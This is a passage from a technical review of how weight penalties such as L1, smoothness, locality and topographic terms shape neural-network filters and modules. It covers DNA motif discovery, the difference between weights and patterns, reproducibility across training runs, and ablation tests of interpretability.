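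| Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Overlap penalty | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G A T A | G A T A | 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 | 8 |
| G . T . | . A . A | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 |
| G A . . | T A . . | 0 | 4 |
| G A T A | . . . . | 0 | 4 |

L1 discourages the duplicate but gives the other three arrangements the same score. The overlap penalty also discourages the interleaved pair in the second row. In the third row, filter 2 fires two letters later than filter 1, and filter 1 has no weights where their windows overlap, so the overlap penalty is zero. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that two filters can still split a motif in half. Splitting is sometimes correct. For example, the protein REST binds a motif in two halves, and the distance between them varies.

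Both penalties are zero for the first 10 of 40 passes through the data. They increase over the next 20 passes and remain constant for the last 10. This lets the network find useful patterns before the penalties push its filters apart.

### How many motifs the filters recovered

Tseng and colleagues call their network ARGMINN. Its first layer has 8 to 20 filters, and attention layers then select the positions that matter and combine their information. They compared it with three alternatives:

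- an ordinary network with three convolutional layers;
- ExplaiNN, which Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues (2023) introduced in *ExplaiNN*, and which gives each filter its own small network and adds up their outputs;
- TF-MoDISco, a method that Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) describe in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, applied to the ordinary network after training.

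The table combines results from six synthetic and five real datasets. It counts a motif once for each dataset where it is expected, and accuracy is the plain average over datasets.

| Result | ARGMINN | Ordinary network | ExplaiNN | TF-MoDISco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: motifs recovered, of 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Synthetic: patterns matching those motifs | 11 | 18 | 25 | 98 |
| Synthetic: patterns matching no planted motif | 0 | 22 | 13 | 43 |
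| Real: motifs recovered, of 18 | 17 | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| Real: patterns matching no relevant motif | 9 | 12 | 12 | 99 |
| Synthetic: accuracy | 91.2% | 87.2% | 89.4% | as ordinary network |
| Real: accuracy | 74.8% | 75.3% | 75.9% | as ordinary network |

On synthetic data, every method recovered every motif, but some of the matches were poor. For the left half of the REST motif, the ordinary network's best filter had a q-value of about 0.37, meaning roughly 37% of matches at least that good would be false. ARGMINN's best filter had a q-value below 10⁻¹³. For each of the other ten motifs, ARGMINN's best filter was also a closer match than the ordinary network's.

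The test on real data is less independent. Tseng and colleagues built the list of expected motifs by pooling the best matches from all the methods and keeping those supported by the literature, so a motif that every method missed would not lower any method's score. They also trained each network from three random starts and kept the one with the best test accuracy. ARGMINN's accuracy on real data was about half a point below the ordinary network's. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the other networks use signals unrelated to motifs, such as the overall share of G and C.

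### Penalties or architecture?

ARGMINN differs from the ordinary network in its later layers as well as its penalties, so the table cannot separate their effects. Tseng and colleagues also added both penalties to an ordinary network, and its filters then showed clean, relevant motifs without duplicates. This is the most direct evidence for the penalties, but they reported only pictures of the filters, without a count of matches or the network's accuracy.

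They also trained ARGMINN 100 times on a synthetic dataset with a single motif, varying the overlap strength from 10 to 100 million and the L1 strength from 0.00001 to 1. Accuracy and similarity to the true motif barely changed, which makes it easier to choose the strengths. But the experiment included no network without the penalties. Even the weakest penalties may have been enough to produce the motif, or the architecture may have produced it by itself.

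Koo and Eddy's work makes the second explanation plausible. When they restricted second-layer filters to one position at a time, 75% of the first-layer filters matched planted motifs, even with a pooling window of only 2. ARGMINN's attention layers also process the first layer's outputs one position at a time before combining them, although they also receive information about position. ExplaiNN recovered 15 of the 18 motifs in real data without an overlap penalty, probably because its separate networks can't easily assemble a motif from fragments.

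The first layer's activation function also affects whether filters learn motifs. *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations* (Koo and Ploenzke, 2021) replaced the first layer's ReLU with an exponential. If a motif gives a sum of 5 and the background a sum of 1, ReLU outputs 5 and 1, while the exponential outputs about 148 and 2.7. Later layers cannot easily correct amplified background noise, so the first layer has to suppress it.

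In a network with four convolutional layers, about 95% of the filters with an exponential activation matched planted motifs. On real DNA, 58% matched a motif for one of the 12 proteins studied, compared with 1% for ReLU. Accuracy did not have to be sacrificed for either result. Filters with a logarithmic activation showed no recognisable motifs until the researchers added strong weight decay. The same weight decay helped a ReLU network much less, so the effect of a penalty on filters can depend heavily on the activation function.

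### Importance scores computed after training

TF-MoDISco leaves the network as it is and builds motifs from importance scores, which estimate how much each letter in a sequence contributed to the prediction. The main steps are:

1. Calculate a score for every letter. One way is to change the letter and measure how the prediction changes.
2. Cut out short stretches whose total scores stand out from the background.
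3. Compare the stretches with one another and group similar ones.
4. Align the stretches in each group and average them to obtain a motif.

This avoids the problem of split motifs. Suppose one filter detects G.T., another detects .A.A, and the second layer requires both. Changing any letter of GATA then lowers the prediction, so all four letters receive high scores. Shrikumar and colleagues developed the method to handle split motifs, using scores that combine information from every unit in the network.

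However, the scores can be unreliable. Tseng and colleagues used three methods to score the same five sequences on a network with nearly perfect accuracy. The scores were noisy, and the methods sometimes disagreed about whether a true motif raised or lowered the prediction. The team also reports that, for most datasets, extracting motifs this way takes more than ten times as long as training the network.

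Their comparison still puts TF-MoDISco at a disadvantage, because it analysed the ordinary network, which was 77.1% accurate on the synthetic REST data, compared with 88.3% for ARGMINN. If that network had not learned a motif properly, no analysis of it could recover the motif. Another of their tests compares the motifs themselves more fairly, by using the same program, FIMO, to search for binding sites with each method's motifs. TF-MoDISco's motifs located a larger share of the planted sites in all six synthetic datasets. The gap was widest for the protein E2F6, where TF-MoDISco's motifs located 58% of the sites and ARGMINN's located 36%. The share of reported sites that were correct was higher with ARGMINN's motifs in three datasets and with TF-MoDISco's in the other three.

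TF-MoDISco's many near-duplicates may have helped here by covering more variants of each motif. A set of filters with no redundancy is easier to read, but not necessarily better for finding binding sites. ARGMINN can also locate sites from its attention scores, without a separate search. On the synthetic data, these sites were correct more often than those FIMO reported with either set of motifs, but they did not always include more of the true sites.

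Networks with readable filters can also give more accurate importance scores. Koo and Ploenzke found that networks with exponential activations in the first layer gave more accurate importance scores for planted motifs than other networks did, even when the other networks predicted equally well.

Researchers still read motifs directly from first-layer weights. *WTKO-CNN* (2026) does this for a network that distinguishes accessible DNA in normal mouse samples from accessible DNA in samples with a gene knocked out. The paper takes the letter with the largest weight at each of a filter's ten positions, and repeats the training five times because the filters vary between runs. This rule ignores how large the largest weight is. A position with weights (2, 0, 0, 0) and one with weights (0.02, 0.01, 0, 0) both become the letter A, although the latter has almost no effect on the filter's output.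 An L1 penalty could set those small weights to zero, but the rule would also have to allow blank positions.

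## How can one tell whether a tidier filter is a truer one?

Researchers who simulate a neuron or plant a motif in random DNA can compare each filter with a known answer. Nobody knows in advance what the filters of an image classifier should look like, so people tend to judge them by how tidy they look. This is risky because a smoothness penalty makes filters smooth whether or not the data support it.

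### A smooth filter fitted to noise

Linear regression shows how much of a filter's tidiness can come from the penalty alone. Suppose the pixels are independent with variance 1, and the labels are unrelated to the images. The best filter is zero everywhere, but training on a finite set gives every weight a small random value. In a long row of such weights, neighbours are uncorrelated, and half of the filter's energy (the sum of its squared weights) is in waves with periods shorter than four pixels.

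On the same data, a penalty on squared differences with λ = 1 gives neighbouring weights a correlation of 0.67 and reduces the share of energy in fine waves to 11%. The total energy drops to 27% of its former value, but many programs hide this drop by rescaling a filter's brightness before drawing it. The reader then sees meaningless soft light and dark blobs at full contrast.

*"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (Offert, 2017) discusses images synthesised to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Without constraints these often look like noise, so researchers add a preference for natural-looking images. What the viewer sees partly reflects that preference, and Offert calls this kind of regularisation a "pre-interpretation" of the picture. A penalty on first-layer weights goes further, because it changes the network as well as the picture. Offert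 advises against using a single image to represent a network's internal state. For filters, one could follow that advice by showing several penalty strengths and several training runs side by side.

One reply to this objection is that a prior is harmless, and even helpful, when it is right. With one minute of recording, Park and Pillow's penalised filters came much closer than unpenalised ones to the unpenalised filters estimated from 20 minutes. Brain scans allow a similar check. A linear decoder predicts what a person is seeing or doing from the activity at thousands of points in the brain, and its weights form a map much like a filter. *Total variation regularization for fMRI-based prediction of behaviour* (2011) found that a total-variation penalty predicted continuous quantities better than the reference methods did, and categories equally well. The maps also resembled those from a standard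 analysis that tests each point separately, though the penalised regions may have been more compact.

Better prediction is good evidence that a penalty has reduced the overall error, but it is little evidence that the fine detail is right, because errors in low-variance patterns barely change a unit's output. The penalty has the most control over those patterns, which are also the ones that make a filter look rough.

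### What the usual scores miss

Several scores can replace the judgement "looks clean". The simplest counts connected patches of weights above a cutoff. Another is the effective number of pixels, which is 1 divided by the inverse participation ratio that Ingrosso and Goldt used:

effective number = (Σ w_i²)² / Σ w_i⁴

A third measure is the share of energy in fine waves, again defined as those that repeat in fewer than four pixels. The table shows all three measures for four rows of weights, using a cutoff of 10% of the largest weight.

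| Filter | Weights | Patches | Effective number | Energy in fine waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | 0 1 2 3 2 1 0 0 | 1 | 3.1 | 1% |
| Bump, shuffled | 2 0 1 0 3 0 1 2 | 4 | 3.1 | 27% |
| Edge detector | 0 0 1 3 −3 −1 0 0 | 1 | 2.4 | 39% |
| Alternating wave | 1 −1 1 −1 1 −1 1 −1 | 1 | 8 | 100% |

The patch count depends on the cutoff. If the cutoff is high enough, only the 3 in the shuffled bump survives, and the filter counts as one patch. The count also ignores sign, so the alternating wave is one patch too. The effective number is the same for the bump and its shuffled version. The edge detector has a higher share of fine waves than the shuffled bump, and more than three times the share of the smoothed noise in the regression example. Ranking filters by smoothness would therefore place that noise above a working edge detector.

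Filters that the network needs can also score poorly on locality. In the task that Ingrosso and Goldt designed, localised filters detected images with long-range correlations, while wave-shaped filters that covered the whole image detected images with short-range correlations. A penalty that removed the waves would have removed the detectors for the short-range class.

If a filter's weights average zero, its effective number of weights equals the total number of weights divided by their kurtosis. In *Semantically Interpretable and Controllable Filter Sets*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2018) used kurtosis to sort the filters of an autoencoder trained on 8 × 8 colour patches. They labelled a filter an edge filter if its kurtosis was above 5 and a colour filter if it was below 2. Each filter had 192 weights, so edge filters had fewer than about 38 effective weights and colour filters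 had more than 96. They chose these limits by trial to separate the two groups, so the limits would need to be checked before being used on other filters.

One can also fit a standard shape to the filter, such as a bell-shaped Gaussian or a striped Gabor function, and measure the share of the filter's energy that the fit leaves unexplained. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fits Gabor functions to estimate each filter's position and orientation. Without an extra layer before these filters, the same network learned a mixture of oriented filters and round blobs, so a poor Gabor fit may only mean that the filter detects a different kind of feature.

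A fit needs a baseline, because a flexible function can match almost any small filter. A Gabor function has eight parameters (height, two for position, two for width, orientation, stripe spacing and phase), while a 3 × 3 kernel has only nine weights. Fitting the same function to shuffled copies of the filter shows how well it can fit by chance. Untrained filters are another baseline. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) scored first-layer filters by dividing the peak of their frequency spectrum by its mean, which should be high for regular stripes. Filters trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 1.99 and random ones 1.73, with standard deviations of about 0.5, so the score barely distinguished trained filters from random ones.

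Shuffled weights are too easy a baseline for a penalised filter, because even smoothed noise is smoother than its shuffled copies. A fairer control is to train the same network with the same penalty on randomly assigned labels. Any tidiness in the resulting filters comes from the penalty and the image statistics, so only tidiness beyond that level can reflect what the network learned about the real labels. When Pellegrini and Biroli pruned networks trained on arbitrary categories, a test much like this control, the local filters did not appear.

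### Weights and patterns

Even a perfectly estimated filter does not have to look like the thing it detects. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish the weights that extract a signal from the pattern that the signal makes in the input. In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a signal s together with a disturbance d, and a second sensor picks up only the disturbance:

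x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

In an image, s could be the brightness of an object, d the lighting of the whole scene, and x₂ a patch of plain wall. The weights (1, −1) recover s exactly, since (s + d) − d = s. Only x₁ contains the signal, so the signal's pattern is (1, 0). The weight of −1 on x₂ cancels the lighting and does not show that x₂ contains the signal.

Removing the second weight makes the filter look tidier and more like the pattern, but it makes the output less accurate. If s and d are independent with variance 1, the best remaining weight on x₁ is 0.5. The output is then 0.5s + 0.5d, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

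If the two pixels lie far apart, a locality penalty pushes the filter towards this loss. Suppose the filter's centre is at x₁ and the penalty is 0.01 × distance² × w₂², added to the mean squared error. Setting the gradients to zero gives these weights:

| Distance between the pixels | w₁ | w₂ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.98 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −0.67 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.22 |
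| 20 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.40 |

If the pixels are neighbours, a smoothness penalty does the harm, and a locality penalty does almost none. With a smoothness penalty of (w₁ − w₂)² and λ = 1, the best weights are 0.33 and 0, and the error is 0.56.

For a single linear output, Haufe and colleagues recover the pattern from the weights with a simple formula:

pattern_j = Cov(x_j, output) / Var(output)

The formula applies exactly to a first-layer unit's sum before the ReLU. In the example, the output is s, which has a covariance of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so the formula gives (1, 0). If all inputs are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the pattern is proportional to the weights. Researchers who stimulate the retina with white noise can therefore read a neuron's filter as its pattern. Pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so a unit's pattern and weights can differ widely.

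To test whether penalties bring a classifier's weights closer to the true pattern of the signal, Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 sensors on an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the two upper corners. They trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 examples and compared both the weights and the computed patterns with the true pattern.

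| Penalty on the weights | Correlation of weights with true pattern | Correlation of computed patterns with true pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| L1 | 0.65 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The penalties brought the weights closer to the pattern. But with or without a penalty, the weights were large in the upper-right corner, where there was no signal, because the classifier used that corner to cancel the disturbance. Haufe and colleagues conclude that regularising the weights does not make them interpretable as a picture of the signal. A sparse filter may extract a signal present in many inputs, and a dense filter may extract a signal present in just one. Haufe and colleagues still consider regularisation indispensable when data are scarce, since the pattern is only as accurate as the extracted signal. They suggest putting assumptions about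 the signal's layout into a penalty on the pattern. They did not test spatial penalties on the weights, but the two-pixel example shows that the same conflict arises with those penalties.

In their recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, the weights were rough and the computed patterns smooth. A single small source in the brain produces a known shape on the scalp, which provides an independent check. The shape produced by the best-fitting source correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with the five patterns, but only at 0.27 to 0.56 with the corresponding weights. A rough filter can therefore extract a signal whose scalp pattern is smooth and physically plausible.

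Patterns, however, are also biased toward smoothness. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.999, noise left over from initialisation made the weights unequal, at 0.523 and 0.477. The formula turns both into 1.00, which removes the noise. On photographs it would smooth even a completely random filter, because the images contain little fine detail. This smoothness at least comes from the data, and computing the pattern does not change the network, but a smooth pattern does not prove that the unit has learned anything.

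### Do separate training runs agree?

If a filter reflects the data, a network trained from different random starting weights should learn a similar one. To check this, researchers match up the filters of the two runs, because the order of units is arbitrary, and then calculate the cosine between each pair, which is the sum of the products of their weights divided by the product of the filters' lengths. The cosine is 1 for filters of the same shape and 0 for unrelated ones.

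L1 can score badly on this measure even if its predictions are stable. Separate runs may keep different pixels from a nearly identical pair, which produces filters with a cosine similarity of 0. Prabhushankar and colleagues, citing earlier statistical work, say that L1 also keeps an arbitrary filter from a group of highly correlated ones, but they do not test this. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016) measures the weight maps of decoders and finds that those of sparse decoders are much less stable than those of non-sparse ones when the training data change.

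Very strong penalties can raise agreement for the wrong reason. As *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* points out, a heavily penalised map underfits, so it depends less on the training data. A penalty that forced every filter into the same smooth bump would give perfect agreement but a useless network. The decoder that predicts best may not have the most stable map either. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding* (2016) therefore chooses the penalty strength by combining accuracy with an estimate of interpretability. It reports that this gives more informative maps from magnetic recordings of the brain.

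Agreement on a summary score is weaker evidence than agreement on the filters themselves. Lufkin and colleagues trained a single unit from 30 random starts. Its inverse participation ratio was nearly the same each time, but the starting weights largely determine where the localised patch ends up. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared four image classifiers that all learned edge and colour-blob filters in the first layer, but the most active edge filter was horizontal in two and vertical in the other two.

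Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, measured how ordinary weight penalties affect agreement. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input from many hidden units, or features, of which only a few are active at a time. Theirs had 1,568 features and read MNIST images directly, so each feature's incoming weights are a first-layer filter. Its outgoing weights form a second image, which the feature contributes to the reconstruction. In the runs below, they kept the length of the outgoing weights fixed, so the penalty acted only on the filters. This prevented training from reducing the penalty by shrinking the filters and enlarging the outgoing weights to compensate.

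| Penalty | Average best cosine | Features with a match above 0.7 | Strictly shared, all features | Strictly shared, live features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 48.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| L1 | 0.55 | 51.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Weight decay | 0.39 | 42.9% | 12.5% | 22.5% |

The first two columns of results compare outgoing weights across three random starts. A feature is strictly shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both match it to the same partner, with both cosines above 0.7. A feature is live if its incoming and outgoing weights are still at least slightly similar. Weight decay made agreement worse on the first two measures but much better on the strict one. The number of strictly shared features rose from about 27 to 197, so the gain does not come only from excluding dead features.

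Leftover starting noise could explain part of this. If two runs learn the same filter, but 40% of each filter's energy is random noise, the cosine between them is about 0.6 and they fail the test. Weight decay would remove noise on the MNIST pixels that are always black, which would raise the cosine without changing what the network has learned. Jedryszek and Crook did not test this. They suspect that, at least in their language-model experiments, much of the benefit of weight decay comes from reducing the number of live features, and that a smaller autoencoder without the penalty might learn similar features.

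They also drew features shared between two runs next to randomly chosen ones, using an autoencoder without any weight penalty. The shared filters looked like clean strokes and curves, while the random ones looked noisy. Since no penalty had shaped these filters, this is some evidence that a clean look can go with a reproducible feature. Reproducible weights can still mislead. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the patch in the corner that had no signal was highly stable from one dataset to the next.

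### Removing a filter, or part of one

A more direct test of what a filter does is to set its output to zero and measure how much worse the network performs. The result can understate the filter's role if other filters do the same thing. For example, if two identical filters each contribute half of a score, removing one may not change any classification, even though removing both may change many. Jedryszek and Crook kept or removed different groups of features in their autoencoders and compared the reconstructions. In the autoencoder trained with weight decay, a small group of features whose incoming and outgoing weights closely matched accounted for most of its ability to reconstruct digits.

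Deletion can also test a filter's label. Prabhushankar and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier on the outputs of their edge filters alone. If the labels are right, removing colour from the test images should barely affect its accuracy. Its accuracy remained steady as colour faded, while the other methods that used colour images became less accurate. This supports the division into edge and colour filters, though it does not show that every filter is labelled correctly.

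One can test whether the untidy part of a filter matters by removing only that part. Redman and colleagues removed single first-layer weights and measured how the distribution of the unit's sum changed, and the same method works with the network's loss. If deleting the stray weights outside a filter's main patch leaves held-out accuracy unchanged, even on unusual images, those weights were probably noise. If accuracy falls and does not recover after the later layers are retrained, the network was using them, as in the example with x₂. Without retraining, accuracy may fall only because the later layers are adjusted to the old filter, which was a weakness of the experiment in which Wang and colleagues smoothed trained kernels.

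### Evidence from human readers

None of the penalty studies described so far appears to have asked independent readers to interpret filters trained with and without a spatial penalty. The researchers mostly relied on their own inspection of the filters. Prabhushankar and colleagues, for instance, compared L1, weight decay and the elastic net, which adds the two. They found a clear visual concept in every elastic-net filter and none in those trained with weight decay, but this was their own judgement of one set of filters per penalty.

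They also compared the filters' outputs with people's ratings of distorted images. They calculated a quality score from the outputs for an original image and a distorted copy, then correlated it with the ratings. For the mildest colour distortions, the correlation was 0.72 with the elastic net, 0.56 with L1 and 0.08 with weight decay. For the strongest, it was 0.58, 0.62 and 0.57. The elastic net's filters, which were the clearest, thus matched people's ratings much better than the others for the mildest distortions and about equally well for the strongest. The raters never saw the filters, so these results don't show that anyone understood them.

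Language models can judge features in place of human readers, with some loss of certainty. Jedryszek and Crook had one model describe features of a small language model and a second use each description to predict when the feature would be active. Features trained with weight decay agreed much better across training runs, but they were not always easier to describe. Only 185 of 300 sampled features received a valid description with weight decay, compared with all 300 without it. The average score for valid descriptions was essentially the same in both cases.

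First-layer filters would be fairly simple to test with people, because a computer can calculate the right answer. A reader could look at a filter and two images and choose the image that gives the larger sum. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% correct would take roughly 350 independent judgements for each type of filter. The test should include filters trained on randomly assigned labels, to see whether readers find meaning in smoothed noise, and unpenalised filters blurred only for display. If readers do as well with the blurred filters as with the penalised ones, they don't need the penalty during training, and the network can keep whatever fine detail it uses.

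## Does a clearer first layer make the whole network easier to understand?

A first-layer filter shows how one unit reads the input, but the network's answer also depends on what the later layers do with that unit's output. A penalty on first-layer weights does not act on those layers. In one small digit classifier, simplifying only the later layers made the computation easier to follow than simplifying both the later layers and the filters.

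### A digit network small enough to draw

The classifier comes from an informal experiment that researchers described on an online forum. Their MNIST network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and classified over 95% of test images correctly after three passes through the training data. They wanted to draw it as a diagram with an arrow for each weight, but its 26,432 weights (784 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 10) were too many. So they removed the small weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. Pellegrini and Biroli used much the same method to prune their network, and obtained local filters.

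Pruning every layer left 539 weights, but the diagram still had 963 points and 1,173 arrows. Most arrows ran from pixels to the first hidden layer, so the researchers replaced them with a picture of each unit's filter. Some filters showed clear shapes, while others looked like randomly chosen pixels. The diagram explained some decisions. For example, the network rejected "0" for an image of a 1 mainly because one filter detected ink in the middle. But the connections after the first layer were still hard to follow.

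The researchers then left the first layer dense and pruned only the other two.

| Version | Weights kept | Accuracy | Filters | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers pruned | 2% | 90.5% | some clear shapes, some apparently random pixels | hard to follow |
| First layer left dense | 95% | 93.5% | less clear | easy to follow |

The second version has far more weights but a simpler diagram, because each first-layer filter is drawn as one picture, whether it has ten non-zero weights or 784, while each weight in a later layer needs its own arrow. The researchers concluded that the number of weights is probably not the best measure of a network's interpretability, though they relied on their own impressions of a few small networks.

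Even the simpler diagram did not fully explain how the network worked. The score for the digit 2 was the same for every image, so the network chose 2 whenever the scores for the other nine digits were low enough. A reader of the post noticed that the network mostly worked by ruling digits out, and that two filters that counted against a 1 responded strongly to the foot of a 7, which is odd because a 1 also has a vertical stroke that ends at the bottom.

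The reader's explanation was that the makers of MNIST had shifted each digit to put its centre of mass in the middle of the image. Suppose a 1 is a column of five equally dark pixels, so its lowest pixel is two rows below its centre of mass. Adding four pixels beside the top one makes a 7 and raises the centre of mass, so the lowest pixel is now 2.9 rows below it. After centring, the 7 therefore extends lower in the image than the 1. The tail of a 2 likewise extends further right than a 3.

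If the reader is right, the network can classify many digits by how far they extend in each direction, without detecting curves or checking whether strokes join. Inspecting a tidy filter would not show this, because it depends on how the images were prepared. The reader suggested centring each digit's bounding box instead, which should force the network to use another strategy, but the post reports no such test.

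The diagrams worked poorly for convolutional networks. Even after the researchers pruned a network with three convolutional layers until its accuracy fell to 80%, the diagram for a single digit had 1,659 points. A kernel with one remaining weight still adds hundreds of arrows, because it applies that weight at every position. The network's computation can therefore be hard to trace even when its kernels are small and easy to view.

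### Charging every connection for its length

A locality penalty, unlike pruning, takes account of where connections lead. It can be extended from the first layer to the whole network by giving each unit a position and penalising long connections. In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, Jacobs and Jordan (1992) simulated networks that learned with such a bias. The units developed local receptive fields and sent their outputs to local groups of units, and the networks tended to divide a task into subtasks.

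Part of that division may have come from the positions the researchers chose for the units. In *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000) discuss a task in which a network receives an image of one of nine objects on a 5 × 5 grid and must identify both the object and its location. They argue that Jacobs and Jordan obtained separate "what" and "where" modules only because Jacobs and Jordan had fixed the units' locations in a way that favoured this separation.

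Di Ferdinando and colleagues instead used simulated evolution to choose which outputs each of 18 hidden units fed, and trained the weights in the usual way. On average, 12.2 units fed only the "what" outputs, 4.7 fed only the "where" outputs and 1.1 fed both. The task therefore favours a division even without a penalty on length. Every hidden unit could receive input from the whole grid, so a network can have separate modules without local filters.

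Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, allow units to change places during training. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, has three parts:

1. Give every unit a position. The units of a layer lie in a row, or on a grid if the input is an image, and the layers lie one above another.
2. Add λ × Σ length × |weight| to the training loss. The length of a connection is A × (sideways distance) + y, where y is the gap between layers. A similar, smaller term penalises the units' offsets.
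3. Every few hundred steps, take the units with the largest total weights and swap each with the unit in its layer that lowers the penalty most. The weights move with the units, so the network's predictions stay the same.

With A = 0, the second step is ordinary L1. For digit images, Liu and colleagues used A = 2 and y = 0.5. A connection with weight 1 that runs straight ahead has a penalty of 0.5, while one with the same weight that crosses half the width of the layer has a penalty of 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. The length penalty shrinks the longer connection three times as fast, while ordinary L1 would shrink both at the same rate.

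The swaps matter because gradient descent cannot easily move a useful connection. Suppose the left input feeds the right hidden unit, which feeds the left output, and the right input feeds the left hidden unit, which feeds the right output. All four connections have weight 1 and cross the full width, so the penalty is 4 × 2.5 = 10. Swapping the two hidden units makes all four connections run straight and lowers the penalty to 4 × 0.5 = 2. Gradient descent would have to remove the old connections and build new ones to reach the same arrangement, and the network's predictions might get worse in the process.

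On MNIST, the method lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 98.0%. Liu and colleagues kept the pixels in place during the swaps, so each filter could still be viewed as an image. During training, the network dropped pixels near the edge that are always zero, so the first layer used a smaller part of the image. This shrinkage is weak evidence for the length penalty, since plain L1 would also remove the weights on those pixels.

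Liu and colleagues found 38 first-layer filters with large total weights, which they describe as more than edge detectors. The filters contained some relationships across the whole image, so a penalty on length throughout the network did not reduce them to small patches. Most weights in the middle layer were negative, which they interpret as a strategy of checking an image for patterns that a digit should not have. The reader of the forum post saw a similar strategy in the pruned network.

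The method's best test uses formulas, because the researchers know the right structure. One network learned to calculate x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ from four inputs, and it split into two separate halves, one for x₂ and x₄ and the other for x₁ and x₃. The loss rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. On two other sets of formulas, it rose roughly eightfold and elevenfold, though from very low values. In a different regression task, L1 alone gave a sparse network without clear modules, and adding both the length penalty and the swaps gave the clearest diagram.

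These diagrams can look simpler than the networks are. Liu and colleagues draw every weight as a line whose thickness depends on its size, so small weights are present but invisible. Modules that look separate may also depend on one another. A network that learned addition modulo 59 formed three modules, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Tiny random changes to the starting weights (standard deviation 0.000001) led to quite different connections in the last layers, although most modules stayed in the same places.

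### Testing modules by disabling them

A module is more useful to readers if it has a job they can check. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applied a length penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and moved an agent through small grids, either to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles or to find the right one of two keys.

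They replaced length × |weight| with a logarithm, roughly log(1 + length × |weight|), which favours sparse networks more strongly. For connections of length 1, two weights of 1 have the same L1 penalty as one weight of 2. With the logarithm, the penalty is 1.39 for the two weights and 1.10 for the single weight. After training, they pruned the smallest weights and trained the network further without the penalty.

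The networks formed modules that each controlled movement along one axis, such as up and down. To test this, Soligo and colleagues set all of a module's parameters to −50, which should disable it. In one network the agent then moved forwards and backwards 83% less often, and in another it moved up and down 95% less often. With a weaker penalty, the modules were less distinct. Disabling one reduced up and down movements by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right movements by only 42%.

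Separate modules first appeared in the second and third layers of weights, while the first layer still shared inputs between them. In the task with two keys, both modules used the input that identifies the right key, however strong the penalty was. The network needs that information for movement in either direction, so it would perform worse if the first layer sent it to only one module. The inputs were coordinates rather than pixels, and training could rearrange them, so there were no filters to view as pictures.

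When modules began to appear, the average reward was about 12% lower in the two obstacle tasks and 0.8% lower in the task with keys. The final networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than ordinary ones. Training took 17% longer.

In the video game Pong, the sparse network kept strong connections from the opponent's position. The opponent normally follows the ball, so its position helps predict where the ball is, but a network that relies on this can fail against an opponent that plays differently. Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the input and retrained the network, and performance fell only slightly. Other researchers had already found this flaw in Pong networks, so the diagram confirmed a known problem. The example also shows how a first layer can help when each input has a plain meaning, because a reader can learn more from a large weight on the opponent's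 position than from a large weight on pixel 412.

### Giving neighbouring units similar roles

A topographic penalty places units on a grid and encourages neighbours to behave alike, but it does not penalise long connections. *Interpretable Neuron Structuring with Graph Spectral Regularization* (Tong, van Dijk and colleagues, 2018) applied one to the outputs of a hidden layer in an MNIST classifier. The layer's units formed an 8 × 8 grid, which later convolutional layers processed as an image. After training, each digit activated its own region of the grid, and test accuracy was 98.0%, similar to that of networks with L1 or weight decay. A 9 misclassified as a 7 activated much of the region for 7, so the mistake was visible on the grid, but the grid didn't show which strokes caused it.

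Deb, Deb and Murty introduced TopoLoss, a penalty that acts on weights and works with large image and language models. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether it makes a vision transformer easier to interpret. They used the form

penalty = α × Σ over neighbouring units of (sum of squared differences between their weights)

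and applied it in all 12 blocks of the network, to the weights that carry the output of attention, the operation that combines information from different patches of an image. The penalty did not act on the first-layer filters that read the pixels. They trained three networks at each strength on photographs in 100 classes.

Their main test, activation patching, copies the outputs of selected units from one image to another:

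1. For a class such as "dog", find the 16 units that respond most strongly to it.
2. Run the network on an image of another class, but replace those 16 outputs with the ones from an image of a dog.
3. Measure how much the score for the class changes, and divide by the change when the 16 units are chosen at random.

| Penalty strength α | Accuracy | Change relative to random units | Average distance between the 16 units |
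|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 1.68 | 10.60 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 2.27 | 10.53 |
| 1 | 59.6% | 2.79 | 9.95 |

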